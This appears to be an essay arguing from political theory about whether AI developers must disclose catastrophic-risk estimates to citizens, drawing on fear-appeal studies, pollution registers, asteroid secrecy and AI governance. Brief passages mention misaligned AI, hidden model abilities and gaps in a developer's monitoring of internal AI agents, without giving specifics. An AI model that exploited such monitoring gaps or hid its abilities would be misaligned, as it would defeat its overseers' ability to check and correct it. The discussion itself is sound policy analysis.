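| Bigsby and Albarracín | The action works | 0.35 | 81 |
| Bigsby and Albarracín | Nothing about whether it works | 0.18 | 60 |
| Bigsby and Albarracín | People can take the action | 0.29 | 44 |
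| Bigsby and Albarracín | Nothing about whether they can | 0.31 | 104 |

Warnings that also tell people the remedy works have roughly twice the effect of those that don't, while telling people they can carry out the remedy makes no clear difference. A developer that published only its 2% estimate would be giving a warning without a remedy. These results suggest that people would be more likely to act if they also learned that a law could halve the risk. The developer would not need to dramatise the danger, since Tannenbaum and colleagues found that highly frightening messages worked no better than moderately frightening ones. They also found stronger effects for one-time actions, such as getting vaccinated, than for habits like regular exercise. Voting in a referendum is closer to getting vaccinated, but keeping the law in place would require longer-lasting support.

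Researchers disagree about what happens when a message offers no remedy. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals still had a modest positive effect without one, and identified no circumstances in which they backfired. *Threatening communication* used a stricter test, including only the six experiments that varied both threat and efficacy and then measured behaviour. In these, threats changed behaviour only when efficacy was high. The two results may be compatible, since a frightening message could change attitudes without changing behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a 2024 review, covered 54 articles, only one of which had measured behaviour. In that study, adding a fear appeal to a flipchart made no difference to how many people had a tetanus vaccination.

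Getting vaccinated is also very different from pressing for legislation. About 80% of the messages that Bigsby and Albarracín analysed concerned health, and most of the precautions protect the person who takes them. Environmental messages, which are closer to a warning about a shared danger, had an average effect of only 0.06, from 11 comparisons. Tannenbaum and colleagues put the effect of messages about the environment and society at 0.24, but they also counted changes in attitude.

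A resident deciding whether to campaign for the safety law may also doubt that enough other people will join her, even if she is sure that the law would halve the risk and that she can vote for it. Neither review measured this doubt. Psychologists use the term "collective efficacy" for the belief that one's group can succeed by acting together. This belief differs from actual collective ability, because a population could easily have the power to pass a law without believing that it does. Publicity might help in a way that private warnings cannot, by letting each resident see that others have heard the same news. The stronger results of the public meetings in Metaketa I fit this explanation, but they do not test it.

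### Experiments on catastrophic AI risk

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments on how people respond to news about AI catastrophe, run in 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines and short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second and third experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

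On a five-point scale, headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause one by 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the rise of 0.31 was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Participants still thought immediate harms more likely than catastrophic ones. A handful of headlines therefore changed their view of the danger but did not make catastrophe their main concern.

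Hoes and Gilardi ran the experiments mainly to answer critics who fear that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes. They found no consistent evidence that it does. Their result removes one possible objection to justifying disclosure by its effects, since warnings about catastrophe would do less good if they weakened support for laws against bias or fraud.

Whether greater concern leads to action is less clear. The researchers also measured willingness to sign a petition for responsible AI development and, in the second experiment, support for AI regulation, but the main text of their article reports only the ratings of risks and benefits. Their participants read rewritten newspaper headlines, not a developer's own estimate backed by test results. A developer's admission might be more convincing than a journalist's warning, because the developer has a financial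 reason to play the danger down. But some readers might take it for advertising by a firm that wants its product to seem powerful.

Other recent studies have also focused on opinions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026 about the size of the risk and how much priority reducing it deserved. People who attend such a talk are not typical of the public, and it is hard to tell what caused any change in their answers without a comparison group. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) randomly varied whether participants read about an AI tool's failure or only about its intended use, and asked who should address the potential harms. This design is a good test of whether disclosure changes whom people hold responsible, although the scenarios describe failures of generative AI tools,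 not catastrophes.

### How information works when few people read it

Published information can influence laws even if most citizens never look at it. A journalist or campaigner may read a technical report and explain an alarming result to a wider audience. Downs expected most people to depend on such free information. A legislator's assistant who sees the story can then consult the report and draft a question for the company or an amendment to a bill. Marcel Claude Reyes played a role similar to the journalist's or campaigner's when he requested the records of the Chilean forest project.

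Journalists seem to use such data. Hamilton found that they wrote more about the worst polluters. *Press and Leaks* (Campa, 2012) examined 25,523 plants between 1998 and 2009 and found more coverage of a plant's emissions where there were more newspapers nearby. Campaign groups have also made the data easier to understand. The Environmental Defense Fund, an American charity, built a website called Scorecard that showed where toxic releases occurred and how serious they were. The charity and most other groups later gave up this work. According to *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, early research found that the register reduced health risks most in states with strong programmes for analysing and publicising the data.

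Reporters at ProPublica investigated figures that showed dangerous emissions in Portland. The figures were public on the EPA's website, but there had been no public outcry or enforcement action. The reporters found that the figures were wrong. Polluters supply much of the data themselves, and publishing it had not been enough to make anyone notice the apparent danger or the mistake. Self-reported data can improve, as Zahren, Iverson and colleagues (2014) found for lead in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*. But an AI developer's risk estimate would be much harder to check than a factory's emissions, which inspectors can measure.

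Investors can put pressure on a company without waiting for new laws. *News Media as a Channel of Environmental Information Disclosure* found that bad environmental news reduced firms' stock-market value by 1.2% on average. *The informational value of Toxics Release Inventory performance* (2013) found that the size and direction of such reactions depend on the industry. The early losses from the inventory's disclosures did not last. For AI, investors' reactions could discourage openness. A developer that disclosed a 2% risk while its competitors said nothing might lose investment to them, which is one reason to require all developers to disclose by law.

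Courts can also use published information, but lawsuits over toxic pollution are difficult and expensive, and most seek compensation for people already harmed. Compensation would be of little use after a catastrophe, so a court would have to stop a dangerous project beforehand, and it would need evidence of the risk before the harm occurred.

Disclosure is more likely to lead to action through regulators and legislators than through the public. California's Proposition 65 requires businesses to warn the public about chemicals that cause cancer. People often ignore the warnings, but *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure* reports that information produced under the law led directly to new state and federal regulation of toxic chemicals. The review concludes that disclosure is most effective when it strengthens other laws, and much less effective when it relies on persuading consumers or moving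 share prices. This is the most encouraging evidence for the instrumental version, because it suggests that hazard information could improve AI laws even if few voters read it.

### What each version of the political ground needs

The instrumental version can hold even when the evidence is weak, if the stakes are high enough. Suppose again that publishing the estimate costs the developer $50 million. The safety law is worth $1.6 trillion to the invented country, so disclosure would be worthwhile even if it had a 1 in 32,000 chance of leading to the law. None of the studies comes close to showing that the chance is that small.

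The possibility of a harmful response is a bigger problem. The badly designed law in the earlier example would leave each resident $5,000 worse off, a total loss of $1 trillion. If disclosure had a 10% chance of producing that law, it would need more than a 6.25% chance of producing the good one to be worthwhile. The finding that fear appeals do not backfire only partly addresses this problem, because Tannenbaum and colleagues measured whether people moved towards the recommended action, whereas frightened voters may be choosing between several laws, some of them harmful. The studies therefore support an instrumental case for disclosure when a good remedy is available and people can find out about it, but they support it less well when politicians are likely to respond to alarm with whatever law they can pass fastest.

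The authorisation version does not depend on how people react, since residents who would ignore the estimate have not given the developer permission to impose the risk. But citizens must be able to understand what they are authorising, so evidence about comprehension still matters. In 2022 the EPA's website was so complicated that the agency urged visitors to watch a video before trying a simple search of the register. A developer that published its estimate in a database like that would not give most people a realistic chance to judge the risk.

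The equal-standing version also does not depend on disclosure leading to better laws, but it gives a reason to care about who benefits from the information. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure* argues that environmental data often helps small groups of sophisticated users while doing little for the communities that live with the pollution. On the instrumental version, that may be acceptable if those users secure a good law. On the equal-standing version, residents can still complain that they are left dependent on the goodwill of both those users and the developer. A resident who could have read a clear account of the danger and chose not to has no such complaint.

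## Is anything owed when citizens together cannot act either?

The residents of the invented country can pass a law that halves their risk, though none of them can do much alone. But other dangers might leave a whole society as helpless as a single resident. The clearest example is an asteroid big enough to cause human extinction that astronomers discover too late to deflect.

### Sommer's case for silence

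In February 2003 Geoffrey Sommer of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, told a scientific meeting in Denver that the public should not be told about an unstoppable asteroid. "If an extinction-type impact is inevitable, then ignorance for the populace is bliss," he said, as Amos reported in *Preparing for The Big One* (2003). If nobody can intercept the asteroid or move people out of its way, a warning saves no lives, so nothing offsets the harm from any panic it causes. According to The Independent's *Armageddon asteroids 'best kept secret'*, Sommer expected both policymakers and the public to overreact.

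The remark came out of a longer study of the economics of warnings. Sommer (2004) treats asteroid impacts as an extreme case of a very unlikely but very destructive danger, and builds an illustrative cost-benefit model that includes how society reacts to alarms. NASA scientist David Morrison's notes on Sommer's conference presentation of this reasoning appear in *NEO News (02/27/04) Planetary Defense Part 3* (Morrison, 2004). Sommer argued that policy should aim for the greatest net benefit to society, and that a warning has little value by itself because its purpose is to let people reduce the harm. A false alarm has costs but no benefit.

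He also thought these costs could easily exceed the direct benefits of reducing the asteroid hazard, since even a tiny percentage fall in world output is a huge sum. The world economy now produces more than $100 trillion a year, so a 0.1% fall would cost over $100 billion. Another speaker at the conference, Mike Belton, proposed spending about $10 billion on asteroid defence over 25 years.

Sommer listed three ways to make false alarms less harmful. Governments could control the information, restrict the searches for asteroids or demonstrate that they can deflect one. His study examines the third option, reasoning that people who have seen a working defence will find alarms less frightening. His wider work is therefore less favourable to secrecy than his remark in Denver. The argument about false alarms does not support that remark, because an inevitable impact is not a false alarm. The only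 harm from a warning in that case would come from how people behaved in the time they had left.

### Replies to Sommer

Lee Clarke, a Rutgers University sociologist who studies disasters, spoke at the same meeting and disputed those costs. He said that five decades of research on earthquakes, tornadoes and plane crashes had found that people rarely lose control, according to TerraDaily's *The Human Dimesions Of A Near-Earth Object Impact* (2003). A year later, in Morrison's notes, he urged planners to stop worrying about panic, especially when that worry serves as an excuse for withholding information.

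Clarke's evidence weakens Sommer's argument but does not fully cover his case. People in an earthquake can dig out their neighbours and expect to rebuild, but nobody has studied a population that knew it had six months to live. Even without panic, many people might stop going to work, and everyone would then have less to eat in the remaining months.

A stronger reply is that the experts might be wrong to think that nothing can be done. In his study, Sommer criticises other analysts for confusing how a policy looks before an event with how it looks afterwards, and his own remark is open to the same criticism. Silence looks harmless if we already know that the asteroid will kill everyone, but officials have to choose a policy beforehand. A policy of silence would apply to every impact they believed to be inevitable, including those they were wrong about.

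Such beliefs can go out of date quickly. The philosopher Andrew Fiala said in a radio commentary, after a meteor exploded over Russia, that nothing could stop a truly catastrophic asteroid. In September 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres wide, and shortened its orbit around a larger asteroid by about half an hour. The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs was roughly sixty times as wide as Dimorphos, so the test does not prove Fiala wrong, but it makes his claim more doubtful. Whether people could prevent an impact also depends on how early the warning comes. The asteroid scientist Clark Chapman told the Denver meeting that engineers could push an asteroid aside given enough time, but that a comet from the outer solar system might leave them only a few months.

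Secrecy also makes mistakes and solutions harder to find. Because Portland's alarming pollution figures were public, ProPublica's reporters were able to discover that they were wrong. If officials hide the orbit of an asteroid, an engineer with a new idea for deflecting it won't know that the idea is needed.

The people who decide that nothing can be done are also the people who keep the secret. Clarke objected that "it's not up to some bureaucrat to keep that from me". Sommer's study holds that those who issue warnings should not stand to benefit from them, and the same should apply to those who stay silent. An official gains little by hiding an asteroid, but a developer that hides its risk estimate keeps its investors and avoids new laws. The developer is therefore a poor judge of whether the public could act on the estimate.

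A known policy of silence would also make good news less believable. By 2003 NASA's survey had found about 650 asteroids more than a kilometre wide, none of them on course to hit the Earth. People have reason to find this reassuring only if they think NASA would have told them if one were. TerraDaily also carried the opening of an opinion piece complaining that the statements in Denver had caused a crisis of credibility for asteroid researchers. According to Dye (2003), in *THE TIME IS NOW*, Sommer's comments angered so many people that he stopped giving interviews on the subject.

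Finally, people can use the news even if it cannot save them. Many would want to know what was coming, and Fiala thought it would be nice to have some warning of an unstoppable asteroid, if only to hold a doomsday party. Citizens could also still govern themselves until the impact, deciding whether to release prisoners, stop collecting debts and close the schools, and how to share out food and medicine.

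### What is left of the political ground

The instrumental version of the political ground judges disclosure by its results and largely shares Sommer's standard. If a warning would not improve any law and would make people's last months worse, this version gives a reason not to issue it.

Suppose experts advise the developer in the invented country that the safety law would not reduce the risk after all, and that alarm about the 2% estimate would cost each resident $400. If the experts are right, the estimate has no decision value for the legislature, and publishing it would cost the country $80 billion. If they are wrong, the law is still worth $8,000 per resident. Publication is therefore worthwhile if there is more than a 5% chance that they are wrong and the country would find out in time, since 0.05 × $8,000 = $400. The instrumental reason to publish disappears only when someone can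 be very confident that nothing would help.

The authorisation version works differently for asteroids and AI. An asteroid impact does not require anyone's permission. But a government that hides the asteroid still taxes, conscripts and imprisons people, and citizens who think they have decades to live do not know what they are permitting it to do with their last few months. That gives them a claim to be told, even though giving or refusing permission would not affect the impact.

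An AI developer can halt its own project, so a catastrophe that the project might cause is not inevitable in the way that an asteroid impact can be. If citizens cannot stop the project, this means only that they cannot force the developer to stop. The taxi driver's passengers are similarly helpless, but that does not mean he may take the risk without asking them. On the authorisation version, they have an even stronger complaint about his power over them.

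It is less clear that this version still requires disclosure. It requires citizens to know about the risk so that they can give or refuse permission, but without a procedure for doing either, they cannot authorise the project however much they know. They could still protest, and an open refusal would make it harder for the developer to claim that the public accepts the risk. But this reason for disclosure is weaker than the one that applies when citizens' refusal would bind the developer.

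The equal-standing version remains the most plausible when citizens cannot act even together. An official who decides that other people are happier not knowing when they will die is treating them like small children, however kind the motive. Being unable to resist makes them more dependent on the official, and such dependence is objectionable on this version. But people would need to know only that the danger exists, how likely it is, when it may strike, and the reasons for thinking that nothing can be done. Those reasons would let others check the excuse for inaction. A detailed list of policy options would be pointless if none of them worked.

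Other considerations can outweigh this claim. If the announcement would lead to riots that killed thousands, officials might be right to delay it. Clarke's research suggests that they should not assume riots would follow.

### Inability that information could cure

A group's inability to act is curable if learning about the danger could help its members overcome it, and permanent if it would remain whatever they learned. The distinction matters because a public cannot organise against a danger it has never heard of.

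Suppose the invented country's constitution prevents the legislature from regulating technology, and only a mass campaign could get it amended. No such campaign exists, because the residents believe the risk is 0.1%. The developer could truthfully say that the residents are unable to pass the safety law. But they are unable partly because the developer has not told them its estimate, so their inability should not excuse it from telling them. The right test is therefore what they could do if they had the information and enough time to organise. If alarm would again cost $400 a head, the instrumental version supports disclosure if it has more than a 5% chance of leading to the amendment and the law.

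A workshop of social scientists in Irvine, California, considered how early warning of an asteroid would affect politics. According to SpaceNews, participants noted that ample warning gives interest groups more opportunity to form, stir up dissent and begin political action. On the political ground, this is one of the main reasons to warn people early, though a planner who wants quick agreement might see it as a drawback.

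Citizens who could once have overcome their inability to act can run out of time to do so. If an AI system might cause a catastrophe within two years and an amendment takes ten, telling people now will not help them pass the law in time, although telling them eight years ago might have. The developer can't then defend its silence by saying it is too late, just as a student can't excuse a late essay by saying the deadline has passed.

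It is easier to establish that citizens will never be able to act when the threat is an asteroid than when it is AI. An asteroid's mass and impact date limit what people can do, and no election can change those limits. When a public cannot control an AI developer, the obstacle is usually a law, a rival country or the public's own government. People have changed all of these before, though seldom quickly.

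### States under federal pre-emption

US state legislatures have passed AI laws that the federal government may override, or pre-empt. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that by late November 2026 the main attempts to do so had come from the executive branch. An executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws and withheld some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered onerous. The White House proposed a national standard in March 2026, and in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal rules override conflicting state laws. None of these was a statute, and the privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to pre-empt state law.

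Congress does have that power. In June 2026, a draft by two House members proposed to pre-empt state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Their bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. A state could still regulate companies that use AI, but its citizens could not pass a new law requiring developers to tell them about the risks. One of the sponsors, Lori Trahan, has since proposed to let states keep laws that protect people more than the federal one does.

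Even under the strictest version of pre-emption, the inability of a state's citizens to act could be remedied. They also elect members of Congress, so pre-emption moves their power to a level where they share it with more people, and they need the same information about the danger to use it there. If the ban were temporary, the information would also be useful later, since voters who learned of a risk in the first year could act on it in the fourth. A federal law that prevents states from requiring disclosure does not prevent developers from disclosing voluntarily, so it does not change their moral duty.

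### Rivalry between countries

A national legislature that is free to pass any law may still be unable to control the danger if developers in other countries continue their work. In September 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, warned that isolated and unverifiable voluntary pauses would not solve the problem (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

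The size of this difficulty depends on how the rival responds. In the table, the total risk is 2% before the law, which costs $2,000 per person and halves the risk from any developer it covers.

| Where the risk comes from and what the rival does | Risk after the law | Net gain per resident |
|---|---|---|
| All from the domestic developer | 1% | $8,000 |
| Half from a foreign rival, which carries on as before | 1.5% | $3,000 |
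| Half from a foreign rival, which speeds up and adds half a percentage point | 2% | −$2,000 |
| Half from a foreign rival, whose country passes the same law | 1% | $8,000 |

If the rival speeds up, the residents cannot make themselves safer by acting alone, and the law would waste their money. But they could still gain from a treaty, provided both countries knew the risk. At the public estimate of 0.1%, halving the risk is worth only $500 a head, so neither country would want to pay for it. On the instrumental version, rivalry is therefore a reason to inform foreigners as well as fellow citizens, because the foreign public has to support the treaty too.

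### Countries without a frontier developer

Most countries have no company that builds the most capable AI systems. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, complained in November 2026 that small countries seldom get to contribute to the rules they live under, according to allAfrica (2026). She agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a developer's models in an emergency, and wanted to make the switch a condition of buying the models. Such a switch could protect a bank in Bridgetown from an AI agent running under a local contract, but it would not protect Barbadians from a catastrophe that began in a laboratory in California.

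According to the all-affected principle, everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Guterres came close to this principle when he said that countries exposed to AI should have a voice in decisions about the technology (EconoTimes, *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence*, 2026). If the principle is right, Barbadians have a claim to help decide how much risk a Californian company may take with their lives, and so a claim to know what the risk is.

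A common objection is that the principle includes too many people. An American decision on interest rates changes the cost of borrowing in Brazil, yet few people think Brazilians should vote on it. It is also hard to identify the voters in advance, since who is affected depends on what they decide. To avoid leaving anyone out, the principle would have to include everyone any option might affect, which would give almost everyone a vote on almost everything. Some philosophers therefore prefer to give a say only to the people a decision binds, such as those who must obey a law.

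This objection is less serious for disclosure than for voting, because an extra reader of a published report takes nothing from anyone, while an extra voter dilutes everyone else's vote. It is also easy to say who is affected by a risk of human extinction, since everyone is. Still, the objection leaves a gap in the argument. Barbadians may be entitled to know about the risk without being entitled to vote in American elections. If so, their entitlement to know can't come from a right to make American law.

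The equal-standing version can fill this gap because it concerns the relation between a developer and the people it endangers, which is the same on both sides of a border. Neither a Barbadian nor an American can put the developer in comparable danger, and the Barbadian has even less influence over the government that regulates the developer.

The authorisation version has more trouble. Lazar holds that the powerful owe explanations mainly to the political community, but no worldwide community has procedures for authorising an AI project. A defender of this version could say that each country must permit any risk to its own people, which would make almost every frontier project unauthorised. Or they could say that permission from the developer's own country is enough, which leaves foreigners with no claim on this ground, although they face the same danger. The first answer better fits the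 premise that nobody may endanger a whole population on their own authority.

### People who cannot vote

Children, many prisoners and most foreign residents cannot vote where they live. The argument from the role of a citizen supports some of their claims to information better than others. A fifteen-year-old citizen will be able to vote in a few years, on laws that may still address the same danger. A foreign resident might never get a vote but can still join a march, write to a newspaper or give evidence to a committee. These ways of taking part in collective decisions require information as much as voting does.

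A prisoner who has lost the right to vote can do less with the information, so on the instrumental version, the developer could ignore her. But the developer has as much power over her as over the voters, and she has lost one of the few ways she had to influence the developer. On the equal-standing version, it would be strange if she also lost her claim to be told.

People in authoritarian states face a harder obstacle. China has several leading AI developers, but its citizens cannot vote their government out. Gibson argued that an employer who prevents workers from refusing a hazard still owes them information about it. Similarly, rulers who prevent their citizens from choosing the law cannot use this as an excuse for hiding the danger. A developer in such a country did not create the political system, and if the state forbids it to publish its estimate, it may have an excuse for staying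 silent, in which case the complaint is mainly against the state.

These citizens may become able to act, since people who learn of a danger sometimes force authoritarian governments to respond. But protesting may put them in prison, and an instrumental argument would have to weigh that harm. The equal-standing argument does not depend on predicting that protest would succeed. It requires only that people can find out what others are risking on their behalf. They may still decide for themselves that acting on the information is too dangerous.

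### The Paris Call and the UN

Two initiatives in November 2026 give some idea of what countries can do together. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised shutdown mechanisms, outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the French group CeSIA thought the call was too weak. It set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. In the call's text, available in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories accept that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

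Two weeks later, President Emmanuel Macron of France said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed. He argued that companies should have to accept its principles before they can sell in signatories' markets. This is only a proposal so far, but it would give countries without a frontier developer some power, because a company that wanted their customers would have to follow their rules.

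Macron was speaking by video to a UN summit in Barbados on 23 November. There Guterres called on governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, common approaches to testing and basic transparency requirements (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The day after the summit, he told the Security Council that a new UN dialogue gives every country a voice in governing AI and that a scientific panel gives them all the same evidence (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

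Interest in the subject has grown. At the General Assembly in 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). At the first meeting of the UN dialogue in July, 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in a discussion on AI.

These countries cannot yet act together as a legislature can, because the General Assembly can only recommend that its members regulate AI. The Security Council can issue binding decisions, but the United States and China can each veto them. A September meeting between President Trump and AI executives produced an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

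The inability at this level looks fixable, though nobody can be confident that governments will fix it within the year Guterres has asked for. Countries have negotiated binding treaties on nuclear testing and ozone-depleting chemicals, and could negotiate one on AI. To agree on limits, they would need to know what the developers have found. Guterres asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses so that countries could learn from one another. A developer that keeps such records secret because no international body can yet act on them makes it harder for governments to set one up.

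## What must be disclosed, to whom and when, if the ground is political?

The records of incidents and near misses that Guterres wants developers to share would be very useful to someone deciding what rules developers should follow, but of little use to someone planning her own life. The ground of the duty therefore affects what a developer has to disclose, to whom and how soon.

| | Individual ground | Political ground |
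|---|---|---|
| Content | The recipient's own exposure and what she can do about it | The total risk, its uncertainty, the alternatives, the safeguards and what a law could change |
| Standard | Enough for a reasonable person in her position to choose | Enough for a reasonably competent citizen to judge how the developer uses its power |
| Recipients | People with a choice to make | Citizens generally and, on the equal-standing version, everyone in danger |
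| Timing | Before exposure | Early enough to pass a law |
| Once the danger has passed | The duty lapses | The record still matters for the next law |

### What a voter needs to know

A resident of the invented country who is considering buying the private precaution needs to know her own chance of being harmed, how much the precaution would reduce it and what it costs. To vote sensibly on the safety law, she also needs to know how confident the developer is in its 2% estimate, what safeguards it already has and how much the law would help.

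She needs to hear about alternatives too. Suppose the developer's engineers have found that a six-month delay would halve the risk for $500 a head. A law requiring the delay would leave each resident $9,500 better off, compared with $8,000 under the original proposal. Learning of this option would therefore be worth $1,500 a head to the legislature, or $300 billion in all, but nothing to someone choosing whether to buy the precaution.

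Uncertainty also matters more to voters than to buyers. The precaution is not worth its price unless the risk exceeds 50%, so it makes no difference to a buyer whether the risk is 1% or 5%. The law is worthwhile if the risk exceeds 0.4%. Voters can therefore support it without knowing the exact number if the developer thinks the risk is between 1% and 4%, but they may want more testing first if the range is 0.1% to 6%.

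Voters need the range of an estimate as well as the best guess, as a recent dispute about how much AI speeds up AI research shows. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that Anthropic publicly described the speed-up in August as significant but less than twofold. In an unpublished version of its risk report, the company gave a central estimate only slightly under two and thought a higher figure plausible. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, later concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. A voter considering a speed limit on AI research might think there was plenty of time at 1.3 and very little at 3.

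### The reasonable patient and the competent citizen

Many courts require doctors to disclose whatever a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider significant when deciding on treatment. An American appeals court adopted this reasonable-patient standard in 1972 in the case of Jerry Canterbury, who was nineteen when he had a back operation without being told by his surgeon that it carried about a 1% risk of paralysis. He ended up partly paralysed. The standard covers a 1% risk of paralysis because it might lead a patient to refuse the operation, but it excludes matters that have no bearing on the patient's choice, such as the hospital's accounts.

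Lazar's publicity requirement sets a different standard. A reasonably competent citizen must be able to check how the powerful behave, so the developer has to disclose its conduct as well as the danger. A patient can decide on an operation without knowing whether the hospital ignored its own safety rules last year, but citizens deciding whether to trust a developer with a dangerous project would want to know whether it had ignored its own.

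Lazar's standard also requires more effort from the audience than medical consent does. He thinks citizenship requires some understanding, so the powerful need not tailor their explanations to each person's abilities. But citizens need not grasp every detail.

A developer can publish a great deal and still not meet this standard. OpenAI released GPT-4 with a 100-page technical paper and a 60-page description of risks and safeguards. Lazar grants that these contained valuable details, but OpenAI would not reveal what data it had trained the model on. His account of legitimate power suggests a better test of what to publish, because under it the powerful must act within limits set beforehand, follow known rules and answer for their conduct afterwards. A developer could meet these demands by publishing the level of risk at which it would stop, the evidence that it has stayed below that level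 and a record of the times its safeguards failed.

He also allows the powerful to explain a whole system of decisions rather than each decision, depending on the stakes. That would let a developer describe its release procedure once instead of defending every minor update. But a release that might cause a catastrophe has high enough stakes to need its own explanation.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) partly does this. It sets out the claims behind the company's assessment and lists reasons the assessment might be wrong, including that models may have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes and that their behaviour may change suddenly as they get larger.

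Most companies volunteer much less. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest companies. Among those that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged a risk of discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, the risk that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Almost no company in the sample acknowledged that competition might lead firms to neglect safety. The sample left out several leading developers because they were not listed on a stock exchange, but the results suggest that companies are more willing to mention familiar harms than ones that might lead to restrictions on the whole industry.

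Saeri and colleagues recommend that every company report on a standard set of risks, plus others that suit its role. The political ground supports standard reporting because voters need to compare companies' reports to judge whether one developer is taking greater risks than another and whether a rule should apply to all of them. The individual ground gives little reason for it, since a person facing one hazard has no need to compare reports.

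### Details that could help someone cause harm

Neither ground gives anyone a claim to instructions for causing harm. Lazar points out that a good explanation depends on what its audience is trying to do. Someone building a Lego model of Hogwarts, for example, needs to know how the pieces fit together. A citizen deciding whether a company should be allowed to sell a model that can help make biological weapons needs to know that the model has this ability, how much difference its help makes, how testers found out and how often the safeguards fail. She doesn't need the model's actual answers, because she isn't trying to build a weapon. They would add nothing to her judgement, and they would be even less use to a resident planning her own life.

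The same distinction applies to weaknesses in a developer's monitoring. Anthropic discloses in its public report that its monitoring does not cover all the work AI agents do inside the company. It leaves out the specific weaknesses to keep them out of search indexes and future models' training data. A voter can act on the general fact without learning how to evade the monitoring, for example by supporting a law that requires fuller monitoring.

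Information that would help competitors is harder to deal with. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The company's stated aim was to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This reason goes beyond commercial interest, since faster progress elsewhere might increase the danger to everyone. But evidence that research is speeding up will often reveal something about how, so the same reason could be used to withhold almost everything voters would want to check.

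METR reduced the problem by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but readers still had to rely on METR's judgement, as Brinsa notes, "much more than would be ideal". METR's earlier assessment of four companies, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, required less trust from readers. It stated that, except where noted, no further redacted information had been important to its conclusions. On the political ground, a redaction matters more the more it affects the conclusion, even if it removes only a few words.

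### Is it enough to tell a regulator in confidence?

If some information is too dangerous or sensitive to publish, a developer could give it to a regulator who keeps it secret. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes such a system. Developers would tell governments about current and future training runs. They would report test results, dangerous capabilities, incidents and near misses to other developers and independent experts as well as governments. The proposal does not list the general public as a recipient.

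To handle disclosures about catastrophic AI risk, a government body would need the security to protect secrets, the technical skill to understand them, the power and resources to respond, and enough independence to respond impartially. Few members of the public could analyse a model's test records, and information sent to 200 million people would not stay secret. On the instrumental version of the political ground, a confidential report to a regulator is sufficient if the regulator has all four qualities and will do what an informed electorate would have done.

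Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that governments still have to develop this combination of qualities. The reporting system they cite as an example also shows how easily such a system can disappear. An executive order by President Biden required American developers to report on their most powerful models, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Voters who had never seen what such reports contained could not easily judge whether they were losing anything.

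*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) argues that government regulators are unlikely to adapt quickly enough. Ball proposes that private bodies authorised by the government certify developers that choose to take part. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. The certifying bodies would compete, with safeguards against a race to the lowest standards. Citizens would then have to trust the certifier and the government department overseeing it as well as the developer. However, Ball's list of possible safeguards includes telling the public about a model's risks and test results, and giving the government access to models for testing.

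The main objection to relying on confidential reports is that citizens must also be able to judge the regulator. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, makes a similar point about outside evaluators, drawing on her work on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. If evaluators visit a company and report only a verdict, nobody can easily tell whether they did a good job, and companies can get away with hiring friendly ones. She accepts that readers will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but readers who can see the evidence don't have to trust the evaluators' judgement on difficult scientific questions.

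Cotra also argues that outsiders can contribute. Outside scientists would be harmed by a catastrophe but have much less to gain from rapid development, so they might strike a different balance between safety and speed. She adds that competitors learn about one another's safety methods mainly from published work, because exchanging them privately is socially and legally difficult. Publication can therefore spread safeguards to Anthropic's rivals, as well as knowledge that Anthropic fears would speed them up.

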